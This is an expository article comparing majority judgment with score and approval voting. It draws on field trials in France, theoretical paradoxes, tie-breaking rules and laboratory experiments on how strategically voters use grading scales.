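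### Are numbers relative and words absolute?

The resampling test cannot show whether words restrain exaggeration, since every method in it used ballots with the same words. Balinski and Laraki argue for that effect separately, on the grounds that voters use undefined numbers relatively and named grades absolutely. They call a grade relative if it depends on who else is standing, and absolute if it depends only on the candidate.

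Their evidence comes from comparing Orsay with a trial that two other French researchers ran on the same day, reported in *Expérimentation du vote par note et du vote par approbation* (Baujard and Igersheim 2007). The researchers invited voters in six precincts in Illkirch, Louvigny and Cigné to fill in two ballots printed on one sheet. Voters gave each of the twelve candidates 0, 1 or 2 points on the first ballot and circled the names of the candidates they supported on the second. Of the 4,604 official voters, 2,836 took part.

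Few of these voters used only the ends of the scale, as strategic voters do in theory. They gave the middle score of 1 more often (22% of all scores) than the top score of 2 (14%). Even among the 736 people who approved a single candidate, only 175 gave one candidate 2 points and all the others 0. However, as at Orsay, they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

On the approval ballots, voters circled 2.33 names on average. Balinski and Laraki compare this with the grades at Orsay. They reason that if approval were absolute, the figure should match the average number of candidates who reach some fixed grade. That number was 0.69 for Excellent, 1.94 for Very Good or better and 3.44 for Good or better, and none of these is close to 2.33. If approval were purely relative, the figure should match the number of candidates given the voter's highest grade, which averaged 1.64, or either of the two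 highest, which averaged 3.83. They conclude that voters mix the two. Voters would approve 2.26 candidates on average if they approved everyone they graded above Good, or everyone with their highest grade when nobody was above Good.

This argument assumes that all voters draw the line in the same place. Suppose instead that 74% of voters approve candidates from Very Good upwards and 26% from Good upwards. The average is then 2.33, even if no voter compares candidates. Voters do seem to have drawn the line in different places. In *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (2010), Baujard and Igersheim compare the two ballots each person filled in. About 2,100 of the middle scores went to candidates the same voter approved, and about 5,200 to candidates the voter did not approve.

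Balinski and Laraki also point out that voters approved about a fifth of the candidates both times, an average of 3.15 out of 16 in 2002 and 2.33 out of 12 in 2007. They argue that a fifth of the candidates cannot be good every time. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the 2007 figure leaves out 120 blank ballots while the 2002 figure includes blanks. With blanks included, the 2007 average is 2.23, or 18.6% of the candidates, compared with 19.7% in 2002. The shares are still similar, but two elections could easily agree by chance.

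The distributions differ more than the averages do. The share of ballots with exactly one approval rose from 11% in 2002 to 26% in 2007. Baujard and Igersheim explain that many of the single approvals in 2007 went to Sarkozy, the only candidate of the traditional right. Voters who judge every candidate on merit will also approve fewer candidates when fewer suit them.

The scores from 0 to 2 provide better evidence. Voters gave the top score to 1.68 candidates on average, and Balinski and Laraki note that this is close to the Orsay figure, where voters gave the highest grade they used to an average of 1.64 candidates. They infer that a 2 marked the voter's favourites. Similar averages alone would be weak evidence for this, but the share of ballots without a 2 also supports it. The table uses the Orsay ballots to show what results to expect under different meanings of a 2.

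| Meaning of a 2 | Average number of 2s | Ballots with no 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.69 | 48% |
| Very Good or better | 1.94 | 11% |
| Good or better | 3.44 | 2% |
| The voter's highest grade | 1.64 | 0% |
| *Actual scores in the other trial* | *1.68* | *5%* |

Differences in where voters drew the line cannot explain this result, because any mixture of the first three meanings that brings the average down to 1.68 leaves at least 18% of ballots without a 2. The relative meaning fits both figures much better. If voters in the other three towns held opinions similar to those in Orsay, most of them probably gave the top score to the best candidates available, whether or not they thought those candidates were very good.

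This doesn't show that the numerical scale caused them to do so. The two ballots also had different numbers of steps. On a three-step scale, a voter who reserves the top step for excellent candidates has only one step for everyone between excellent and unacceptable. The Orsay ballot also asked a question about merit, while the other asked for a score without saying what it meant. A fair test would randomly assign words or numbers to similar voters, with the same question and the same number of steps, and neither trial did this. The 2012 data from Baujard and colleagues support Balinski and Laraki's suspicion that the choice of numbers matters, but they compare numerical scales only with one another.

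Balinski and Laraki cite the similar use of the words across the three Orsay precincts as evidence that they had a common meaning. The average ballot in each precinct had about 0.7 Excellents and between 4.3 and 4.8 Rejects. But Baujard and Igersheim's voters used numbers just as uniformly, with 2s making up between 13.7% and 14.3% of the scores in each of the three towns. Approvals in 2002 were also about equally frequent in every precinct, yet Balinski and Laraki decline to infer a common meaning from them, since voters might only have shared a tactic. Rates would also be equal if every precinct had the same mix of harsh and lenient graders.

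A more direct way to detect relative judgments is to change the field of candidates and see whether evaluations change. Loepp's *Who Else Is Running?* (2020) reports a survey experiment in which some American voters evaluated a candidate alone and others evaluated a candidate alongside a challenger. Under certain conditions, both Republicans and Democrats changed their evaluations of their own party's candidates when there was a challenger. To be absolute in Balinski and Laraki's sense, named grades would have to stay the same whether or not a challenger is present. The Orsay trial could not show whether they do, because every voter graded the same twelve candidates.

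## Objections to majority judgment and the replies, from 2008

In the Orsay simulations, exaggerators failed more often under majority judgment than under summed points, but they still succeeded in thousands of samples. Critics ask how few voters it takes to change a result, and they have also found faults that would remain if every voter were honest. Felsenthal and Machover published their critique, *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, in 2008, a year after Balinski and Laraki's first article. Laraki says that critics, including Steven Brams and Paul Edelman, have mainly objected that the method can reject a candidate whom a majority prefers to every rival, and that a voter can sometimes do better by staying at home.

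### Landslides that fourteen voters can reverse

*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?*, by Richard Darlington of Cornell University, gives figures on exaggeration from a model election. Darlington favours methods based on majority votes between pairs of candidates. In the model, 999 voters are spread along a line of political opinion in a bell curve. Candidate A stands exactly at the middle and candidate B slightly to the right. Each voter's rating of a candidate is 10 minus the distance between them. A is closer to 551 voters and B to 448, a lead of more than 10% of the electorate, and A also has the higher mean and median ratings.

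B's supporters then exaggerate one at a time, starting from the far right. Each gives B the highest rating that anyone sincerely gave and A the lowest. B wins once 14 of them (1.4% of all voters) have done this under majority judgment, compared with nine under score voting. Rounding the ratings to a six-point scale doesn't change the majority judgment figure.

This election is a landslide by head count but almost a tie in ratings, because few voters see much difference between the candidates. Sincere ratings run from about 6.7 to 10, yet the candidates' medians differ by only about 0.02 and their means by about 0.03. Roughly fourteen of the 999 ratings of B lie between the two medians, and each exaggerator who raises B from below B's median to the top moves that median up by one place. Under score voting, A leads by about 26 points in total, and each exaggerator cuts that lead by about three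 points.

*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017) uses an earlier version of the model, with the candidates about twice as far apart. A then leads by 59 voters to 40, and B needs six exaggerators out of 99 under majority judgment and five under score voting. So the tiny percentages depend on how similar the candidates are. In both versions, A's supporters also do nothing in response. If fourteen voters on the far left of the larger model raised A to the top, A would be ahead again.

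Balinski and Laraki get a more favourable result from the French poll of 2012 described earlier, in which Hollande's majority-grade was Good and Sarkozy's was Fair. About 40% of respondents graded Sarkozy above Hollande. Three-quarters of these had already graded Sarkozy above Fair and Hollande below Good, so they could not change either majority-grade by exaggerating. Balinski and Laraki suppose that they all exaggerate anyway, along with all the other Sarkozy supporters who graded the candidates at least two grades apart. Hollande still wins under majority judgment, but he loses if the grades are numbered from 6 down to 0 and averaged, because the same exaggeration lowers his average from 3.00 to 2.56 and raises Sarkozy's from 2.48 to 2.94.

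However, Hollande still wins only because the milder Sarkozy supporters grade honestly. If they exaggerate too, those who liked both men lower the share of voters grading Hollande Good or better from 56.7% to 49.0%, and those who disliked both raise Sarkozy's share from 49.3% to just over 51%. Hollande's majority-grade then falls to Fair, Sarkozy's rises to at least Good, and Sarkozy wins.

The poll and the model differ mainly in how many voters cannot change either candidate's median by exaggerating. Among the model's 999 voters, only 80 of B's 448 supporters (18%) already rate A below A's median and B above B's. In the poll, the figure was 76%. Medians therefore protect most against exaggeration in a contest between opposites, where supporters care most about the result, and least in a contest between similar candidates, where a wrong result does less harm.

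### A winner whom 98 of 99 voters like less

Darlington also gives an example in which nobody exaggerates. Ninety-nine voters grade two candidates from 1 to 6:

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 49 | 2 | 1 |

A's median is 3 and B's is 4, so B wins, although 98 voters prefer A. Their preference for A doesn't affect the result because each of them grades both candidates above both medians, or both below. If all 98 swapped their two grades, the medians would not change. Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010) shows the same conflict with only three voters, in an example adapted from Felsenthal and Machover.

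Balinski and Laraki call such cases contrived. They add that approval voting can produce the same result if half the voters approve both candidates, nearly half approve neither, and the one voter in the middle decides. Darlington replies that with two candidates nobody would waste an approval ballot in this way, since approving both has no effect. This is a good answer about voters who want to affect the result, but it also applies to the 98, who could make A win by exaggerating. When voters vote honestly, the problem can arise under both methods.

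A deeper reply is that majority rule is itself a poor standard, because it takes no account of degree. Laraki illustrates it with this electorate:

| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

A has more Excellents than B (40% against 36%) and fewer Inadequates (24% against 30%). Any sensible reading of the grades puts A first, yet 60% of the voters prefer B. Each of them grades B one step above A, while most of A's supporters grade A two steps above B. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox, and majority judgment avoids it by electing A.

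The example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the majority's choice between two candidates must always win. But it is not a reason to prefer medians to sums, since A also wins under any points system that gives more for a better grade. It also doesn't justify the result among the 99 voters. When each candidate's grades from those voters are listed from lowest to highest, A's grade is better than B's in 98 places and worse only in the middle one. A's grades total 395 points and B's total 298.

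Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, makes this point with an election in which 101 voters give marks out of 20. Fifty give A 20 and B 11, fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one gives A 9 and B 10. B wins by a median of 10 to 9. The hundred voters who prefer A do so strongly, by nine points each, and the one who prefers B does so weakly, by one point, so nobody can defend the result as protecting an intense minority from an indifferent majority. Medians depend on how high the grades are, but not on how far apart each voter places the two candidates.

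Balinski and Laraki also argue from polarised pairs of candidates. A pair is polarised if, whenever one voter grades the first candidate higher than another voter does, that voter grades the second candidate no higher than the other voter does. With such a pair, majority rule never elects a candidate with dominated grades, and Laraki reports a proof that majority judgment is the only method meeting certain basic conditions that always agrees with majority rule. The 99 voters are close to the opposite case. Those who think most highly of A also think most highly of B, so they divide into generous and harsh graders more than into supporters of A and supporters of B.

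How often majority judgment and majority rule disagree depends on the voters. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* reports a simulation with 10,000 voters and 100,000 random pairs of candidates on a two-dimensional map of opinion. On average, about 40% of voters put both candidates on the same side of both medians, and the share approached 99% when the candidates were almost identical. Even so, the two methods disagreed about the winner in only 1,128 pairs, or about 1%. In 840 of these, majority rule chose the candidate nearer the centre.

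These voters all convert distance into ratings in the same way, so the model gives them a perfect common language. Darlington points out that conflicts would be more frequent if some people used mainly the top of the scale and others mainly the bottom. The defence that the examples are contrived therefore depends on evidence that voters understand the grades alike, and the Orsay trial did not establish that they do.

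### Half the electorate

Laslier argues that these results follow from what the highest median means. A candidate's median is roughly the lowest grade in the better half of their grades. Choosing the highest median therefore amounts to finding the half of the electorate that is easiest to satisfy and doing as well as possible for its least satisfied member. This applies the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members, but only after setting half of the population aside.

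Suppose voters are placed on a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with 49% spread evenly over the left half and 51% spread evenly over the right. A candidate at about 0.51 would beat all others in majority votes. The position with the best median is about 0.75, in the middle of the right half, because the voters there are packed slightly more closely. A shift of 1% of the electorate has moved the best position halfway from the centre to the end.

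The example exaggerates the practical danger, because the candidate at 0.75 has only a very small advantage. Half the voters lie within 0.245 of that point, and half lie within 0.250 of the centre. On a ballot with six grades, the two candidates would usually have the same majority-grade, and the tie rule could favour either, depending on where voters drew the lines between grades.

Laraki agrees that majority judgment elects centrists less often than score voting or methods based on pairwise majorities, but considers this an advantage. On this view, a good method should give moderate candidates a better chance than plurality voting does, without guaranteeing that they win. Laslier and Laraki therefore disagree more about whether an election should find a compromise than about how majority judgment behaves.

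### When it is better to stay at home

In *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, Kemm (2023) gives an example of 21 pupils choosing between a high ropes course and a zoo for a school outing. They have four grades: "Cool!", "Nice", "Ok" and "Help, no!"

| Pupils | Ropes course | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 eager | Cool! | Nice |
| 10 reluctant | Ok | Help, no! |
| 1 other | Ok | Nice |

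The ropes course has the majority-grade "Ok" and the zoo has "Nice", so the zoo wins, although 20 of the 21 pupils prefer the ropes course. If one eager pupil is ill and doesn't vote, the zoo has ten grades of "Nice" and ten of "Help, no!". Its majority-grade is the lower middle one, "Help, no!", so the ropes course wins with "Ok". By turning up and voting honestly, the eager pupil causes their own favourite to lose. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox.

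The paradox happens because an eager pupil gives both options high grades. These grades support both medians, but only the zoo's median is at a point where one more grade matters. Instead of staying away, the pupil could have turned up and graded the zoo "Help, no!", and the ropes course would still have won. The paradox is therefore one more reason to exaggerate, since giving one candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade can never lower the first candidate's majority-grade or raise the second's.

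Indifferent voters can change the result too. Laslier describes nine friends whose median grades are Quite good for restaurant A and Acceptable for restaurant B. If two latecomers find both restaurants Excellent, B's median rises to Good while A's remains Quite good, so the group must go to B. If they find both Acceptable, the group goes to A.

A similar problem arises when officials combine districts. In an example Felsenthal takes from Felsenthal and Machover, three regions of 101 voters grade two candidates, X and Y, who have the same majority-grade in every count. The table uses the tie rule for large electorates, which lets the largest group of voters who disagree with a majority-grade decide.

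| Region | Above X's grade | Below X's grade | Above Y's grade | Below Y's grade | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 49 | 21 | **50** | 40 | Y |
| II | 40 | **47** | 22 | 46 | Y |
| III | 41 | 40 | **50** | 48 | Y |
| All three | 82 | 139 | 74 | **145** | X |

Y wins every region but loses the national count. The people who think Y deserves better decide regions I and III, and the people who think X deserves worse decide region II. In the combined count, the largest group is the people who think Y deserves worse, although they did not decide any region.

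Adding points cannot produce this reversal. If Y leads by 5 points in one region, 3 in another and 2 in the third, Y leads by 10 in the country. Laraki reports a converse that he and Balinski proved. Among methods that treat voters and candidates equally and avoid some other well-known paradoxes, only those that add points rule out the no-show paradox. Kemm cites an older theorem that, when voters rank the candidates, only point methods give consistent results after electorates are merged.

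The idea behind such theorems is that a ballot must have the same effect whatever the other ballots are. Each ballot must then contribute a fixed amount to one candidate's lead over another, and fixed amounts can only be combined by adding them. The points don't have to be evenly spaced, so Excellent could be worth 12, Good 7 and Poor 0. A median violates the requirement because a grade's effect depends on where the other voters' grades put the middle.

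Laraki has two replies. One is that critics cannot fairly demand that a method both elect any candidate who beats all others in majority votes and avoid the no-show paradox, since Moulin proved that no method can do both. This answers critics who demand both, but advocates of score voting give up the first property and keep the second. Darlington, who keeps the first, points out that methods with that property suffer from the paradox only when the majority votes form a cycle, which is rare. Majority judgment can produce the paradox with only two candidates, when no cycle is possible.

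Laraki's other reply is that the paradox is less likely than a tie under plurality voting. That may be right for one voter in a large electorate, but people often stay at home in groups. If each pupil in the example represented a thousand voters, one absence would change nothing, but if a thousand of the ten thousand eager voters stayed at home, their favourite would win.

A shorter list of grades removes the paradox altogether. With three grades, which Kemm calls positive, neutral and negative, officials can give each candidate this score:

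- the number of positive grades, if they outnumber the negative ones;
- otherwise, minus the number of negative grades.

The highest score wins, which gives the same result as majority judgment. Anyone who grades A above B must give A a positive grade or B a negative one. Neither grade can lower A's score or raise B's, and a neutral grade changes no score, so voting cannot hurt the voter's favourite. If the pupils' two middle grades become one, the ropes course scores 10 and the zoo −10. Kemm also proves a limited form of consistency. A candidate who wins in two districts also wins in the combined electorate if their score is positive in both districts or negative in both.

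### Do voters have reason to use only the end grades?

If every voter used only the top and bottom grades, majority judgment, which compares medians, and score voting, which compares sums, would both elect the approval winner.

Majority judgment gives voters less reason to give extreme grades than score voting does. Laslier explains that if candidates A and B both have the majority-grade Fair, a voter who prefers A should grade A above Fair and B below it. Grading A Excellent helps A no more than grading it Good.

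Laslier borrows an example from Warren Smith, an advocate of score voting, that shows both the motive to exaggerate and its limit. The example is loosely based on the 2000 American presidential election and uses marks out of 20.

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| *Median* | *4* | *6* | *0* |

Nader wins, though he is the first choice of only 3% of the voters, because Gore's supporters gave him a 6. They have a motive to mark him down next time, but they don't need to give him a 0, since a 3 would leave him behind Gore.

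Giving Nader a 3 can even be better than giving him either extreme. Suppose a Gore supporter thinks that if Nader threatens Gore, both will have medians near 4, but that if Gore falls out of contention and only Nader can still beat Bush, Nader and Bush will have medians near 2. A 3 counts against Nader in the first case and for him in the second, while a 0 helps the voter only in the first and a 20 only in the second. The proof that score voters in a large election never need scores between the extremes does not carry over to medians, because a grade's effect on a median is not proportional to its size.

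However, this calculation requires voters to guess the medians, and many will prefer something simpler. In a race between two front-runners, a voter can always safely give one the highest grade and the other the lowest, even without knowing where the medians will fall. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* lists arguments that campaign workers could give supporters for doing this, including that honest grades might have no effect or even help the opponent, and that a winner with impressive published grades will find it easier to govern. Darlington predicts that voters will take the advice. Once the published ballots show that a candidate lost despite having more supporters, those supporters will suspect the other side of exaggerating and do it themselves at the next election.

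Laslier finds a partial precedent in Bucklin voting, which several American states and cities tried between about 1910 and 1930. Voters ranked the candidates, and if nobody had a majority of first choices, officials added the second choices, and so on until somebody did. Like majority judgment, this method depends on the highest level at which half the voters support a candidate. Many voters named only one candidate, some places responded by making further choices compulsory, and the method eventually disappeared. Laslier notes that voters may have named only one candidate out of habit, not strategy. They also had a stronger motive to withhold support from rivals than under majority judgment, since adding a second choice could only help a rival, whereas grading a rival Poor instead of Reject often changes nothing.

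### How much the tie rule decides

With only six or seven grades, several candidates often have the same median grade, as the three leaders at Orsay did. In the 2012 poll, nine of the ten candidates shared their median grade with at least one other. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines much of the ranking, and nearly all of it when there are only three grades.

Letting the largest group of dissenters decide can produce odd results. In the 2012 poll, the far-left candidate Philippe Poutou and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen both had the majority-grade Poor. Far more respondents graded Le Pen above Poor, 46.1% against 26.2% for Poutou. But slightly more also graded her below Poor, 47.6% against 45.7%. That 47.6% was the largest of the four groups, so she finished behind Poutou.

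Adrien Fabre proposed three alternatives in *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (2021). Call the share of voters who grade a candidate above the majority-grade *p*, the share who grade the candidate below it *q*, and the share who give exactly that grade *m*. The three rules order tied candidates by these quantities:

- **Typical judgment:** *p* − *q*
- **Usual judgment:** (*p* − *q*) ÷ *m*
- **Central judgment:** (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*p* + *q*)

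The table applies them to the five candidates in the poll whose majority-grade was Poor, using Laraki's figures. The last four columns show each candidate's place among the five.

| Candidate | *p* | *q* | Majority judgment | Typical | Usual | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont-Aignan | 40.6% | 33.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joly | 36.8% | 38.5% | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Poutou | 26.2% | 45.7% | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
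| Le Pen | 46.1% | 47.6% | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Arthaud | 24.8% | 49.9% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three alternatives put Le Pen ahead of Poutou. They also respond more smoothly to small changes. If 0.8% of respondents had graded Le Pen above Poor instead of below it, *p* would have overtaken *q*, and majority judgment would have moved her from fourth of the five to first. Under typical judgment she would have stayed second. None of the alternatives would have changed the winner in 2012 or at Orsay, because Hollande in 2012 and Bayrou at Orsay were each the only candidate with the best majority-grade whose *p* was larger than *q*.

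The smoother rules give more voters a reason to exaggerate. Under the original rule, moving a few grades across the majority-grade has no effect unless it changes which group is largest or who belongs to it, but when officials subtract *q* from *p*, every such move counts.

Kemm defends the original rule because of how it would affect politicians. Suppose a mayor makes a decision that moves as many voters from the middle grade to the top as to the bottom. The difference *p* − *q* stays the same. Under the original rule with three grades, a popular mayor's score rises, because it counts only positive grades, while an unpopular mayor's score falls. Kemm thinks this would encourage politicians whom most voters trust to be bold and the rest to be cautious, whereas typical and central judgment would reward avoiding negative grades above all else. No election has tested this prediction.

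## Experiments with numerical scales, 1996 to 2021

Nobody has tested Kemm's prediction, but researchers have tested an older one, that strategic voters use only the ends of the scale when the highest total wins. Some run laboratory elections and pay participants according to who wins, so they know how much each result is worth to each voter. Others ask people at polling stations to score real candidates, and have to infer from the ballots what voters think of them.

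### Paid elections in the laboratory

Approval voting has no middle scores, so its voters show strategy only in where they draw the line. Myerson and Weber, whose model predicts where that should be, took part in an early test of it. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, ran six sessions at the University of Iowa, each with 28 students. Two sessions used approval voting, one with an opinion poll before each election and one without. The students voted in groups of 14, which held eight elections in a row before the experimenters reshuffled them. Everyone knew how many voters of each kind their group contained and what each kind would earn:

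| Number of voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Eight of the fourteen do worst if Blue wins, but they disagree about whether Orange or Green is best. An Orange supporter who also approves Green loses 40 cents if this makes Green beat Orange and gains 90 cents if it makes Green beat Blue. In the model, that voter should approve both whenever a tie between Green and Blue is more than four-ninths as likely as a tie between Orange and Green. The model has three equilibria for these payments, and in each of them four of the eight approve both candidates. The students voted as follows:

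| Ballot | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| *Orange and Green supporters* | | |
| Favourite only | 40.6% | 56.5% |
| Both Orange and Green | 46.4% | 36.5% |
| Anything else | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| *Blue supporters* | | |
| Blue only | 78.1% | 80.6% |
| Anything else | 21.9% | 19.4% |

Without polls, the share who approved both candidates was close to the predicted half. That is weak evidence of strategy, because both of the common ballots are sincere. The stronger evidence is that Orange and Green supporters approved both candidates significantly more often when Blue had led the previous poll or election. If they had approved every candidate worth more than their average payment of $1.03, they would have approved both every time.

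The ballots in the "anything else" rows are never the best choice in a single election, whatever the voter expects. Forsythe and colleagues point out that a voter might still cast one to influence later elections in the series.

Students also tried to mislead each other through the polls. Blue's supporters wanted Blue to look weak so that the other voters would stop approving both of its rivals. Only about half of the poll answers from Blue's supporters were for Blue alone. In the 43 approval polls with a single leader, that leader won the next election outright only 23 times. Blue led five polls and won none of the elections that followed, though one ended in a tie.

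*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports a later experiment with more candidates, which recruited 734 people in France and Canada for 23 sessions. Six sessions, held in Paris with 21 people each, included four approval elections in a row. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20, and each voter had a different position on the same line. A voter earned €20 minus €1 for each unit of distance to the winner. Someone at position 4, for example, earned €18 if the candidate at 6 won and €14 if the centrist at 10 won.

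Under Laslier's rule, these voters compare the expected winner with the expected runner-up, and every other candidate with the expected winner. Suppose they expect the candidate at 6 to win and the centrist to come second. The twelve voters at 9 or above approve the centrist, while only the eight at 7 or below approve the candidate at 6, so the centrist wins, contrary to the forecast. If they instead expect the centrist to win and the candidate at 6 to come second, the same twelve approve the centrist and no other candidate gets more than eight approvals, so the centrist wins as expected.

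The centrist candidate won 19 of the 24 approval elections, including all 12 that came third or fourth in a series, but only about half of the plurality elections. Van der Straeten and her co-authors report that strategic theory predicted individual approval ballots very well but failed under more complicated rules. They conclude that people vote strategically when the calculation is easy enough.

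Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, found that participants chose their best available ballot most often under plurality voting, less often under approval voting, and least often under Borda's method. She analysed their votes with a model in which people think only a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do.

In *Voting under time pressure*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) made participants vote quickly. Time pressure made plurality votes more sincere but had no effect under approval voting. They consider this consistent with the argument that approval voting gives no incentive for strategy. But a test for insincere ballots can miss the strategy the Iowa students used, which was to choose between two sincere ballots.

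For longer scales, *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016) compares a paid laboratory election with a trial at French polling stations in 2012. Laboratory participants used different numerical scales in similar ways, but voters at the polling stations did not, perhaps because a score of −1 means something different beside the name of a real politician. *Some annoying grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Lebon and Igersheim, 2019), a set of workshop slides, adds that voters used middle scores even more in real settings than in controlled ones. Paying people by the result therefore seems to have brought their behaviour closer to the theory, without making it match.

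### Adding one to every score

The polling-station trial took place on 22 April 2012, during the first round of the French presidential election. Of the 4,319 people who voted officially at five polling stations, 2,340 also filled in experimental ballots for the ten candidates. Each participant used approval voting and one other scale, which ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, from −1 to 1 in Louvigny and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

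The participants were not typical of the country, as about 41% said they had voted for Hollande, who won 29% nationally. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, therefore weighted the ballots so that the official votes of each town's participants matched the national result. They could do this only for the 1,294 participants who reported their official vote. Some weights were large, and one Le Pen voter in Strasbourg counted as much as sixteen voters for Eva Joly, the green candidate. Such weighting cannot remove every difference between the towns.

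A strategic voter should use Louvigny's scale (−1, 0, 1) and Saint-Étienne's (0, 1, 2) in the same way. Yet after one point is added to every Louvigny score to align the scales, the average was 0.82 in Louvigny and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted a blank as 0, which is the middle of Louvigny's scale but the bottom of Saint-Étienne's.

Baujard and colleagues looked only at candidates whom the same voter had approved on a separate approval ballot, since voters are unlikely to leave such candidates blank. On the scale from −1 to 1, 73% of voters gave the top score to every candidate they approved. On the scale from 0 to 2, 53% gave the middle score to at least one approved candidate and the bottom score to none. Voters apparently felt that support called for a positive number, and the first scale has only one. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence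 of exaggeration, because the labels alone can lead an honest voter to give it.

The labels affected some candidates much more than others. Changing from 0, 1, 2 to −1, 0, 1 hardly altered the adjusted averages of Sarkozy and Marine Le Pen, whom many voters firmly rejected, but it more than quadrupled the average of Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate who finished last on every scale. Le Pen nevertheless fell from fifth place to eighth. Blanks explain some of the difference between candidates, since voters often skip those they don't know, but blanks cannot explain why Joly's share of top scores more than doubled.

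A second trial, on 23 April 2017, removed both weaknesses by assigning the ballots at random within each polling station and counting every blank as the lowest score. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2021) reports that 1,016 of the 1,874 official voters at two polling stations in Strasbourg took part. The table gives the average scores of seven of the eleven candidates there, with one point added to the averages from scales that include −1.

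| Candidate | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Benoît Hamon (socialist) | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Emmanuel Macron (centre) | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| François Fillon (conservative) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| François Asselineau (little known) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
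| Jacques Cheminade (little known) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

On the three-step scale, the negative label moved Cheminade from just below Le Pen to twice her score. It significantly raised the scores of all six minor candidates on that scale and five of them on the longer one, while Le Pen's and Fillon's scores did not change significantly at the 5% level. Among voters who did not approve Cheminade or Asselineau, many who would have given a 0 at the bottom of the scale were unwilling to give a −1. First place on the three-step scale also changed, from Mélenchon to Hamon, though Hamon led by only 0.07 points.

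Most of these shifts are compatible with strategic voting. A score for a candidate who cannot win has no effect on the result, so even a strategic voter may score Cheminade generously. But Hamon also gained significantly on both scales, and Mélenchon did on the longer one. Both were serious contenders in these polling stations, and the theory of strategic voting does not explain why a new label should have helped them.

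These results strengthen Balinski and Laraki's suspicion that voters do not treat numbers as a neutral measure. They also make exaggeration harder to define, because which scores count as mild depends on where the ballot's designers put the zero.

### How often voters use the ends of the scale

The scale from 0 to 20 offered the most middle scores, and voters used them. In 2012, 42% of all scores were 0 (including blanks), but only 3% were 20. With ten candidates, that is an average of 0.3 scores of 20 per ballot, so at least seven in ten voters gave no candidate a 20. French schools mark work out of 20, often with 10 as the pass mark, and voters seem to have applied the same habits to candidates. About two-thirds of the scores were multiples of five.

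To find out whether the length of the scale mattered, Baujard and colleagues merged the 21 possible scores into three equal bands. About 60% of scores fell in the bottom band, 23% in the middle and 17% at the top. On the scale from 0 to 2 the shares were 61%, 22% and 17%, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that the scale's length creates no major bias.

However, merging the scores hides how close voters came to the ends of the scale. Voters in both towns placed similar shares of candidates in the top third, but this gave a candidate the full 2 points on the short scale and an average of about 16.5 out of 20, or 83% of the maximum, on the long scale, where the top band runs from 14 to 20. Voters also contradicted their own approvals more often on the long scale. About 9% of its users scored a candidate they had not approved above one they had, compared with under 4% on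 the three-step scales.

The 2017 trial compared two scale lengths at two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, in Normandy, where 661 of 1,180 official voters took part. Each participant scored the candidates on a randomly assigned scale, either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

| Share of ballots | 0 to 3 (350 ballots) | 0 to 5 (311 ballots) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two end scores, for all eleven candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
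| Only the two end scores, for the five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Both end scores used, with or without others | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of the theory, because scores for candidates with no chance of winning do not affect the result. In that row, 82% of voters on the shorter scale and 91% on the longer one gave at least one main candidate a middle score. Some of the remaining voters may have used only the ends of the scale without exaggerating, because they strongly liked some candidates and strongly disliked the others, so the share of strategic ballots could be lower than 18% and 9%.

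The distribution of middle scores was consistent with honest voting. Only 7% of the voters who did not approve Le Pen gave her a middle score on either scale, while 40% of those who did not approve Macron gave him one on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer one. Macron, Mélenchon and Hamon received the most middle scores, although they were strong contenders and strategic voters would have had the most reason to give them extreme scores.

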